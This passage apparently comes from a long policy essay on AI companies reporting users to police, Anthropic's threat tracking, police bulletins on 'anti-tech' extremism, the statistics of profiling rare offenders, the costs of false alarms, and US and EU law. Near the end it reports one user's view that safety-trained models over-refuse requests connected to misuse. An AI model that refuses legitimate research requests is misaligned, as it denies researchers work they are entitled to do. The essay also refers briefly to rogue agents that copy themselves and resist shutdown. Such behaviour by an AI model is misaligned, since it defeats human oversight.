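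The ban did little. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but the attacker opened or kept a second account, which the company found only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI had banned the attacker without referring the case to the police, so it didn't know what the attacker did next, and the police didn't know there was anything to look for.

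Some accounts go further than OpenAI's. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's letter unless the planning happened later or on the second account. The chats would settle this, but outsiders can't read them. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

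The obvious political response was to demand more referrals. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued instead for making companies disclose more about how they handle such cases. This would at least produce the missing numbers, which the Canadian government could use to estimate how many referrals a lower threshold would create before asking companies to adopt one.

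Another lawsuit describes a different kind of possible miss, in which human reviewers undid a correct flag. A woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human team reviewed the account the next day, and that it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also claims that the company neither warned those people nor suspended his access.

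### Threats typed to Claude

Companies have become more willing to call the police since Tumbler Ridge. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he repeatedly described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend, and the report led to his arrest, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents. If the summary is accurate, this is the best case for monitoring, because the man had a specific victim and a detailed plan.

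The best-documented Anthropic case also comes from Florida. According to an arrest report that Constantin describes, a woman told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and on September 30 prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, a felony. The sheriff said she told his office that she uses AI like a "diary".

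A police force could count this as a correct flag because it led to a charge. But the charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction would not establish that she intended to attack anyone. Writing a violent thought in what seems to be a diary is also different from sending it to the sheriff, and free-speech law may treat the two differently. Measuring precision requires knowing whether she would have gone to the office with the gun, which nobody can find out once she has been arrested.

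Several other Anthropic referrals concerned threats to the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff or offices. It draws on police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed. Five of the reports were about messages to Claude or to customer support. In each case, Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

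In August a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The employee who spoke to police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident. The police neither arrested nor charged the user, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The user told the Standard that he had been "just fucking around" and was embarrassed. He said this after the police had his name, when he had good reason to call it a joke, but nothing in the public record contradicts him.

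In June an Oklahoma customer who couldn't get a refund told Anthropic's support team that he would come to its office with his pistol. An employee found that he had a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man said Anthropic had done the right thing, and he still uses Claude.

On July 29 another user wrote that they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon with 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive. Anthropic filed its report the next day, and its analyst told the police that he did not find the threat credible, partly because no attack had occurred. A report that late could help the police deal with someone who makes threats, but it couldn't have prevented an attack that afternoon.

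A man threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and the company gave his messages and data to the FBI. South Korean police then visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

The publicly known cases are a poor sample because journalists hear about them through arrests, lawsuits and police records. A referral that police dismissed may never become known, and no one can count how often a visit from an officer changed someone's mind. Still, none of the threats against Anthropic described here is known to have come from a person with a working plan.

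Companies also have an incentive to report weak cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that an AI company faces serious liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. Common Dreams quotes his prediction that companies will "over-disclose", knowing that some of the people they name shouldn't be targets. After Tumbler Ridge, a company that misses an attacker can expect lawsuits and a summons from a minister. A false alarm harms the company much less, because most of the burden falls on the user and the police.

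Futurism also raised the possibility that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats to send armed police to the enemy's home. Reviewers who see only the chat would have little chance of noticing. They could compare the account's payment details and past use with the new messages, but a new account would have no past use.

### Watching the opponents of AI

Anthropic has good reason to take threats to its staff seriously. According to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on April 10, 2026. He then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. Four days earlier, someone had fired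 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers".

In a 2026 investigation for The American Prospect, Daniel Boguslaw described how Anthropic tries to anticipate such attacks. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and that this lets it notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. Boguslaw also found a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to track global threats, including terrorism, crime and "activism".

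In a podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager gave an example of this work. Samdesk, which sells risk alerts, warned his team about an hour in advance that protesters had moved a demonstration forward. The team then took a visiting executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents towards "predictive and preventative" work.

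Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach and sees it as a plan to surveil dissent. He also criticises Anthropic for reporting the man with the AR-15 while refusing to show the police his messages, which left them with only the company's summary and no way to assess the threat themselves. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The criticism about the messages is strong, because the police had less information than the company whose flag they were supposed to check. Withholding the chats protects the user's privacy somewhat, but the police already had his name. Anthropic apparently shared messages in the South Korean case, so its practice may have changed or may differ between agencies.

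The evidence for a plan to surveil dissent is weaker. Checking whether a protest will block a hotel entrance is ordinary security work, and neither the interview nor one word in a job advertisement shows that anyone compiled files on the protesters. But Anthropic hasn't said what makes someone a person of interest, how long that status lasts, or whether attending a lawful protest counts. A list limited to people who have threatened violence would have a far higher base rate than one that included protesters, and outsiders can't tell which kind Anthropic keeps.

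Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of people who used Claude for malicious purposes such as hacking, fraud and biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. These investigations concern what people did with the model, so they are closer to a search for builders of rogue AI than anything in the dispute over protesters. However, the case studies cover only successes, so they can't be used to calculate error rates.

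### Police bulletins on "anti-tech" extremism

Police and intelligence agencies have gone further than Anthropic in describing what an opponent of AI might do. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) summarises a Wired article, also by Boguslaw, about unpublished memos from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and several fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. The memos warn of "anti-tech violent extremism", a term Boguslaw could not find in the FBI's or the department's public documents.

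A New York counterterrorism bureau wrote that rapid adoption of AI might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center listed "observation" and "photography" of data centres among suspicious activities.

The security case for the bulletins is that an attacker may study a building beforehand, and a report of someone photographing its fences could reach police in time to prevent an attack. Agencies would naturally warn each other after someone fired shots at a councillor's house because of a dispute about a data centre. A suspicious activity report also isn't an arrest, and an analyst can compare several weak reports and notice that the same car appears in each.

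Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Wired that such reports are extremely unreliable and often concern vague or innocent behaviour. He feared the new label would be applied to ordinary people who lawfully oppose the AI industry.

A simple calculation supports his view on photography. Reporters, property developers, drone hobbyists and residents with noise complaints all photograph data centres. If the police received reports on 10,000 such people in a region in a year, and one of them was planning an attack, 9,999 of the reports would be false alarms. An attacker could also look at satellite pictures online and never appear in the reports. Reports would be more useful if limited to rarer acts, such as testing a locked gate at night.

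Opinions would be an even worse indicator. Moreno-Gama had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A profile that included concern about extinction from AI would match the man accused of the attack, his alleged target, and much of the field of AI safety.

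The category can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. It starts with people who throw firebombs. An analyst who wants earlier warning adds protests that might turn violent, and another adds people who look closely at the buildings where protests might happen. Each addition can be defended as a way to miss fewer threats, but together they include a resident who photographs a data centre for a planning meeting.

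These bulletins all focus on people who hate or fear AI, not on people who would build a rogue one. A deliberate builder may admire AI, pay for a subscription and never attend a protest. The two groups could overlap, since someone who wanted humanity gone might attack a data centre and later try to release an uncontrollable agent. But a list of AI's opponents would mostly contain people who want to prevent a rogue AI, including some of those best able to recognise a builder and most likely to report one.

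## What happens when people know they are being profiled?

Wired has described previously unpublished police memos on "anti-tech" extremism, so anyone can now find out that some police treat photographing a data centre as suspicious. A resident who needs a picture for a planning meeting will probably still take it, but someone planning an attack has a good reason not to. The share of photographers who are planning an attack may therefore be even smaller than before.

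Any profile can lose accuracy in this way. Its designers measure its accuracy on records of people who didn't know which behaviours would count against them, and the result holds in future only if people keep behaving as they did. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it.

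A classifier can lose almost all of its advantage over guessing when people change their data in response to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a simulation based on Hardt and colleagues' experiment with spam reviews on a Brazilian social network. A program classified 81 percent of cases correctly when nobody reacted to it, but only about 54 percent when the people being classified could change their data. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

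### Checking the same people repeatedly

One response is to rely less on the profile when choosing whom to check. Press (2009) calculated how much less in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Press imagined a population with one dangerous person and an agency that can check only a few people at a time. The agency knows exactly how suspicious each person is but, like an airport checkpoint, keeps no record of whom it has already cleared.

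Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 is dangerous. A hundred of the 1,000 fit a profile, and each of them is nine times as likely to be the dangerous person as each of the other 900. The dangerous person is then equally likely to fit the profile or not, since 100 × 9 = 900 × 1.

If the agency picks people at random, it needs 1,000 checks on average to find the dangerous person. If it picks them in proportion to suspicion, each person who fits the profile is picked once in 200 checks and each of the others once in 1,800. The average of 200 and 1,800 is 1,000, so using the profile doesn't shorten the search on average. The agency finds a dangerous person who fits the profile much sooner, but it rechecks the same innocent people so often that it takes much longer to find a dangerous person who doesn't fit.

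The best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their suspicion. Someone nine times as suspicious gets three times as many checks. The averages are then 400 and 1,200 for the two groups, and 800 overall.

In general, if *p* is the chance that a given person is the dangerous one, and *q* is that person's share of the checks, the average number of checks needed to find the dangerous person is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone. When *q* equals *p*, every term is 1, so the sum equals the number of people, however good the profile is. The sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to √*p*.

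An agency that kept records could do much better by checking each person once, starting with the most suspicious, which would take about 300 checks on average in this example. AI companies do keep records, so Press's assumption that the agency keeps none fits them poorly at first. But a user cleared in March may start building something dangerous in June, so the company has to keep rechecking people. Press also found that an ordered list helps less when checks often fail to recognise the dangerous person.

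The statistician Xiao-Li Meng objected that Press had minimised the average number of checks, when an airport should minimise the probability of missing someone who is carrying a bomb, because it has only one chance to stop them. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) gives an example with 880 passengers and enough staff to check 220. Checking the 220 most suspicious passengers misses the terrorist 15 percent of the time, compared with 33.75 percent for the square-root rule and 75 percent for random checks. As the number of chances grows, however, the best rule approaches random checking.

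The table applies both measures to the example of 1,000 people, with 100 checks in each round. The last column assumes that the dangerous person has learned the profile's criteria and no longer meets them.

| Rule | Found in one round | Found within ten rounds | Average checks needed | Average checks if the person no longer fits the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the 100 who fit | 50% | 50% | no limit | never found |
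| In proportion to suspicion | 28% | 72% | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Square root of suspicion | 17% | 76% | 800 | 1,200 |
| Random | 10% | 65% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Meng's objection is correct for a builder who could release a rogue AI within an afternoon. Someone who needs months of preparation gives an agency several chances to catch them, so the square-root rule does better. Scientific American's *Face Value* points out that this rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get even for terrorists and which nobody has for builders.

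Random checks don't require estimates of how likely each person is to be a threat, and nobody can avoid them by learning a profile. In *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (UT Austin, 2010), Press said that random checks are "robust against false assumptions" and also deter people. Los Angeles airport uses software to randomise its checkpoints and patrol routes, according to *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication*.

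Random checks are nearly useless for finding builders in a large population, though. An agency that checked 100,000 of 10 million people at random would have about a 1 in 10 chance of including at least one of the 10 builders. Random checks make more sense for a few hundred employees with access to a model's weights, because a company can check them often enough that each one expects to be checked.

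### Can profiling increase crime?

Press assumed that the number of dangerous people stays the same whatever the agency does. The law professor Bernard Harcourt dropped that assumption in *Against Prediction*. If police concentrate on one group, its members are more likely to be caught and may commit fewer crimes, while everyone else is less likely to be caught and may commit more. Total crime can therefore rise if the profiled group responds less to policing than other people do.

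Moving searches to a profiled group can catch more offenders and still increase crime. Suppose 10 percent of the profiled group are carrying drugs, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, and police move 100 searches from the others to the profiled group. Those 100 searches now find about 10 offenders instead of 5. If each extra search deters 0.1 offences in the profiled group, and each search taken away from the others allows 0.2 more, the change prevents 10 offences and causes 20.

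The argument depends on which group responds more, and Harcourt conceded in *Minority Report* (2011) that "we have no idea". He guessed that a group with a higher crime rate is probably harder to deter, because whatever drives its members to crime may also make them care less about punishment. In a review of the book, the criminologist Peter Moskos found the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice. *Targeting the Majority* (2006) similarly distinguishes people whom policing could deter from people in groups that commit more crime on average. A profile built to find members of high-crime groups may miss the people who could be deterred.

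Harcourt (2006) argued in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* that terrorist organisations can respond to profiling by recruiting people who don't fit the profile. Palestinian suicide bombers in Israel were at first religious young men, but from 2002 they also included secular people, women and teenage girls. Rare attacks are especially hard to profile because the long gaps between them leave attackers plenty of time to adjust.

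Attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack. When American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated that the screening prevented 41 to 67 hijackings. Later studies that Harcourt cites found a proportionally larger rise in other attacks, such as assassinations and hostage-taking. This evidence comes from screening everyone, and Harcourt found no empirical study of whether profiling has the same effect on terrorism.

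Switching can sometimes benefit the public. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, two of the economists who studied the metal detectors, pointed out that a security measure can push terrorists towards less harmful attacks. Someone who settled for a weaker AI model to avoid attention would be less dangerous too.

### The economists' case for profiling

Harcourt was arguing against economists who thought profiling could be an efficient use of police time. The best-known version of their case is a model of highway searches in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001). In the model, police want to find as many offenders as possible for their effort, and drivers consider the risk of a search before deciding whether to carry drugs.

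Police who care only about finding drugs search a group more if its hit rate, the share of searches that find something, is higher. Members of that group respond by carrying drugs less often, and this continues until every group has the same hit rate. These police may therefore search one group far more than another and still have equal hit rates. If one group's hit rate stays lower, police are searching its members more than the aim of finding drugs can explain, which suggests prejudice.

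Knowles and colleagues tested this on 1,582 searches of drivers by Maryland police. In 63 percent of the searches, the driver was Black. Police found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched and 32 percent of the white drivers, which under the model is consistent with no prejudice between those two groups. The figure for Hispanic drivers was only 11 percent, which suggests prejudice against them. But the test depends heavily on the model. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross (2003) generalised the model and found that the figures for Black and white drivers could also fit prejudice against either group.

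Equal hit rates don't answer Harcourt's objection, because finding the most offenders is a different goal from having the fewest offences. In the 100-search example, police who followed hit rates would keep moving searches to the profiled group until the rates were equal, and each move would increase total offences. Knowles and colleagues accepted that such cases are possible, and wrote that requiring police to ignore race could sometimes make the fight against drugs more efficient.

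Both arguments assume that people weigh the risk of being caught. If Bostrom was right that no punishment would deter his "apocalyptic residual", watching those people more or less closely wouldn't change how many there are. Profiling would then produce neither Harcourt's increase in offending nor the economists' deterrent effect, and a profile would be useful only if it found people in time to stop them.

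Hit rates would never become equal either. Knowles and colleagues mention in a footnote that members of a sufficiently rare and determined group might carry drugs every time, because police wouldn't find it worthwhile to wait for them. People who deliberately build rogue AI to cause destruction could be such a group. An agency would also find too few of them to measure a hit rate.

Reckless developers are different, because many of them want to run a business or stay out of court. If regulators watched only people with extreme opinions about AI, an ordinary start-up might feel safe skipping a test before releasing a self-sustaining agent. Harcourt's argument is serious here, because reckless people may far outnumber malicious ones.

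### Costly signs and cheap signs

Even people whom no punishment would deter can change their behaviour to avoid being caught. *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (Persico and Todd, 2004) extends the highway model to drivers who change some of their characteristics so that police search them less. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies which signs remain informative after such changes.

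Hardt and colleagues describe this situation as a game. One player publishes a rule for sorting people, and the other players see the rule and may change the things about themselves that it measures. They make a change only if they would gain more from a better result than they would lose by making it.

The first example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to choose pupils by the number of books in their homes. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

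The school can partly correct for this if it knows what a place is worth to parents. Suppose it wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would buy up to 50 books to get a place. If the school asks for 150 books, only families that already own at least 100 will buy the rest. The school gets roughly the pupils it wanted, but some families have to buy books they have no use for.

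Other signs are hard to change because the person's goal depends on them. A spammer could remove the link to malicious software from a message, but the message would then be useless. The link therefore remains a good sign of spam even after spammers learn that a filter looks for it.

In the spam simulation, a program that correctly predicted how people would respond recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, reaching about 80 percent. But its designers had many confirmed examples of spam and knew how hard each change would be to make, while a company looking for builders lacks both the examples and that knowledge.

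Builders also have more to gain from avoiding a flag than harmless people do. Being flagged could end a builder's project, while a harmless person may not know or care about the profile. Suppose half of builders and 1 percent of harmless people show an indicator, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 50. If nine in ten of those builders stop showing it, the ratio falls to 5. If 99 in 100 stop, it falls to 0.5, and anyone who still shows the indicator is less likely than average to be a builder.

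Nobody has measured how hard it would be for a builder to give up each of the candidate indicators for rogue AI, so the ranking below, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement.

| Indicator | What a builder would lose by giving it up | Value once builders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that AI should replace people | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Asking a company's chatbot about self-replication | Some convenience | Little |
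| Removing a model's safeguards | A model that reliably cooperates | Some |
| Buying large amounts of computing power | The ability to run a powerful model | Most of it, for builders who need such a model |
| Taking a closed model's weights | The model itself | Nearly all |
| Running an agent that copies itself and resists shutdown | The project | All |

A sign that is hard to avoid giving stays as useful as it was before people knew about the profiling, though it may not have been very useful. Large purchases of computing power, for example, will remain a weak indicator, because legitimate start-ups need it as badly as people building rogue AI do. The most reliable signs also tend to appear late. By the time someone is running an AI agent that copies itself, an agency may have only hours to respond.

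Opinions are at the top of the table because people can keep them to themselves. A profile based on opinions would therefore be least accurate for the people who had thought most about avoiding it.

Keeping a fixed profile secret offers only limited protection. Its details can leak, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out its rule by observing repeated results.

Polygraph tests have the same weakness. The National Research Council's 2003 review warned that deliberate efforts to influence a test could make it less accurate, particularly when the person taking it was a serious security threat. A spy has a strong motive to prepare and may have help from a foreign intelligence service. Most accuracy studies use volunteers or ordinary criminal suspects, so they may overstate how well the test works on spies.

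### Who still gets caught

Many people don't adapt. Most of the lone-actor terrorists whom Schuurman and colleagues studied had not tried to keep their plots secret. In early 2026, news came out that OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, yet people went on typing threats to Claude that summer and autumn. Nobody knows how many others read the news and stopped.

A profile that people know about will tend to catch careless and impulsive people. How much safer that makes the public depends on how dangerous they are compared with careful people.

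Suppose there are eight careless builders and two careful ones, and a profile catches 80 percent of the careless and 5 percent of the careful, or 6.5 of the 10 on average. If each careless builder has a 1 percent chance of successfully releasing a rogue AI and each careful one has a 40 percent chance, the profile reduces the expected number of releases by only 12 percent, from 0.88 to about 0.78.

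The agency might not notice the difference, because everything it learned about builders would come from the ones it caught, who would mostly be careless. If it tested an updated profile on those cases, the profile would appear to work very well.

Catching careless people prevents far more harm if they can do as much damage as careful ones. If every builder in the example had a 40 percent chance of success, the same profile would cut the expected number of releases by 65 percent. In the past, people too careless to hide a plan often couldn't carry out a complicated one either. AI agents that do most of the technical work and published code such as Automaton's could weaken that link.

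## What do false alarms cost, and what does the law allow?

A profile will flag harmless people whether or not it catches careful builders. How much this hurts them depends on the response. An analyst may just add a note to a file, or the flagged person may lose an account, a job, the right to fly or their freedom.

### From a note in a file to an arrest

In 2004 the photographer James Prigoff tried to take pictures of a rainbow painted on a gas tank in Boston, but security guards told him to stop. Months later, agents from a counterterrorism task force visited his home in California and questioned a neighbour about him. Nobody accused him of a crime, but his neighbour now knew that counterterrorism agents were interested in him. This is close to the mildest harm a false alarm can do.

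A note in a file can do much more damage once another agency reads it. Canadian police wrongly described the engineer Maher Arar to American officials as an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. In 2002 the Americans detained him as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him and held him for almost a year. A Canadian inquiry found no evidence that he had committed any offence, and concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on the Canadian information. Canada paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars. An AI company that refers a user to the police has as little control over who receives the name next as the Canadian police had.

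Losing an account can be serious because people now keep much of their lives in one. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. The New York Times reported that Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and that Google closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost his phone number and years of email and photographs. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only to another AI system. If that system makes the same mistakes as the first, an appeal won't correct them.

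In 2014, federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, on suspicion of misusing a database of dams and lying about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges before trial, but her employer fired her anyway. She fought the dismissal until 2022, when the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

Travel bans have produced the best-known errors. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was on her way to a conference in January 2005 when police handcuffed her at San Francisco's airport. An FBI agent had put her on the No Fly list after misreading a form. The State Department then revoked her visa. The government conceded that she was no threat, but it fought her lawsuit until 2014, when a judge ordered it to correct its records.

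In a 2025 report, GAO wrote that Americans are typically unaware of their status on the terrorist watchlist, which includes the No Fly list. Some had missed flights or gone through extra searches because officials confused them with someone else or had kept them listed for too long. Travellers can complain to DHS TRIP, a redress programme. The Department of Homeland Security has said that about 98 percent of those who complain have no connection to the watchlist. Most of them only share a name with someone on it or had trouble for another reason, so the figure doesn't measure how many people on the list belong there.

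The most serious false alarms end in arrest. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through a database covering tens of millions of people. The computer returned 20 similar prints. Examiners decided that one of them, from an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, was a match. Spanish police doubted the match, but the FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks, until Spain matched the print to an Algerian man. Mayfield received an apology and $2 million. A search of a database that large is likely to find an innocent person whose print looks very much like the right one.

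### Who gets flagged by mistake

The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners didn't know Mayfield was a Muslim when they first matched the print, but that his religion and his work as a lawyer for a convicted terrorist probably contributed to their failure to reconsider after Spain raised doubts. A reviewer who is supposed to catch a program's mistakes can make them worse in the same way, by treating innocent facts about a flagged person as confirmation.

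Some programmes have used religion or ethnicity much more directly. After 2001, a New York police unit mapped the cafes, shops and mosques where Muslims gathered. In 2012, a police chief testified that the unit had produced no terrorism leads in his six years in charge. In 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter had been convicted by then. Many AI researchers come from China, so a search for people who might steal a model's weights could easily repeat this pattern.

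People with mental illness are also at risk of being wrongly flagged, because many supposed warning signs are ordinary effects of being unwell. Suppose a tenth of a population has a history of mental illness, and a profile that counts isolation and unemployment as warning signs flags 3 percent of the harmless people in that group and 1 percent of the harmless people outside it. A quarter of all false alarms would then fall on that tenth. In the year to March 2025, about a third of the people referred to Britain's Prevent programme had a recorded mental health condition or a condition such as autism. Some of them surely needed help, but they may learn to hide their troubles if asking for help puts them in contact with counterterrorism police.

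### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people whom nobody has flagged. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it discourages something lawful. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney looked for one among readers of the English Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the documents Edward Snowden leaked, and another to the months after.

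Views dropped by about 30 percent at the break between the two lines. When Penney left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 percent. Without that article, views rose by about 41,000 a month before the break and fell by about 26,000 a month after it.

Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15 percent in the same month, so only about 10 percentage points of the drop were specific to the terrorism-related articles. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which people have less reason to fear reading. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26 percent and views of the others by about 19 percent. After a statistical correction for the similarity between consecutive months' views, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. The estimated size of the chilling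 effect therefore depends heavily on the method, but views of the terrorism-related articles fell more in every comparison.

There are other reasons for caution. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the later decline, though the comparison articles had the same problem. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the drop. There was no true control group, since anyone online could have heard the news.

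Other researchers have found smaller or briefer effects. Penney cites two such studies. In one, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after June 2013. In the other, Sören Preibusch used Bing search data and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". Together, the studies make a modest, immediate effect likely, but it is uncertain whether the effect lasts.

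A chilling effect could make a profile slightly more accurate. If a quarter of the harmless people who read about self-replicating AI stopped, and every builder kept reading, the indicator's likelihood ratio would rise by a third. For example, a flag's chance of being right would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7,500, a tiny gain for the loss of so much lawful reading.

### Researchers who look like suspects

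People who study a danger tend to read the same material and do some of the same things as people who pose it. In 2008 Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research. Police arrested him under the Terrorism Act, held him for a week without charge, and later paid him £20,000. In 2015 an official at Staffordshire University questioned a master's student in terrorism, crime and global security after someone saw him in the library with a book called *Terrorism Studies*.

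AI safety researchers are in the same position, because their ordinary tests match several of the candidate indicators for builders. Suppose a population of 10 million includes 2,000 such researchers, and a profile flags 80 percent of them and 1 percent of other harmless people. The researchers would make up 1,600 of about 101,600 false alarms, or less than 2 percent. An auditor who looked only at the totals would be unlikely to notice that the profile had flagged most of the researchers.

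A company could exempt known researchers. This would help staff at established institutions, but not students and independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. It would also make a disloyal researcher harder to detect. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, his job would have given him similar cover.

Models that refuse requests already cause a milder version of the problem. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues that training models to resist misuse makes them "paranoid" about anything remotely connected to it, though this is one user's theory, prompted by one incident. Researchers can at least see a refusal and rephrase the request, but they may never find out that a program has flagged them.

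### What American law allows

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that the government may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. An American may therefore say that AI should replace humanity, or argue that somebody ought to release a rogue AI one day. Threats are a separate category, so Florida prosecutors could charge the woman who told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office.

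*Brandenburg* restricts punishment but doesn't stop the police from reading what people post in public. Chilling effects alone are also a weak basis for a lawsuit. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged the Army's monitoring of civilians, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had shown no specific harm beyond the chilling effect. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so an AI company may close an account because of a user's opinion.

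A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, limits what the police may keep in intelligence databases that several agencies share and that certain federal grants fund. An agency may enter someone only if it has reasonable suspicion, meaning enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a "definable criminal activity". It may not record someone's political or religious views unless they relate directly to that activity. It must also delete or revalidate each entry within five years.

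Courts have never defined reasonable suspicion as a numerical probability, but a profile that is right once in 10,000 flags would be hard to defend under any reading of the term. The regulation has a large gap, because police store tips and suspicious activity reports separately, under a looser standard. Prigoff and four other men sued over that standard, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2019. The police bulletins that treat photographing a data centre as suspicious rely on this kind of report.

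### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

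The ban would apply if police in an EU country scored everyone who rents computing power by their payments, choice of models and opinions, and treated the highest scorers as likely criminals. It would not cover detectives who used a program to examine a suspect whose account had received a model's stolen weights.

The ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". An agency could add one fact from outside the profile, or have an officer approve each result, and argue that the ban no longer applied. A court might reject that argument if the officer approved every result. The act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a government would probably classify a search for builders that way. European Commission guidance suggests that the ban usually doesn't cover a company that profiles customers to protect its own business.

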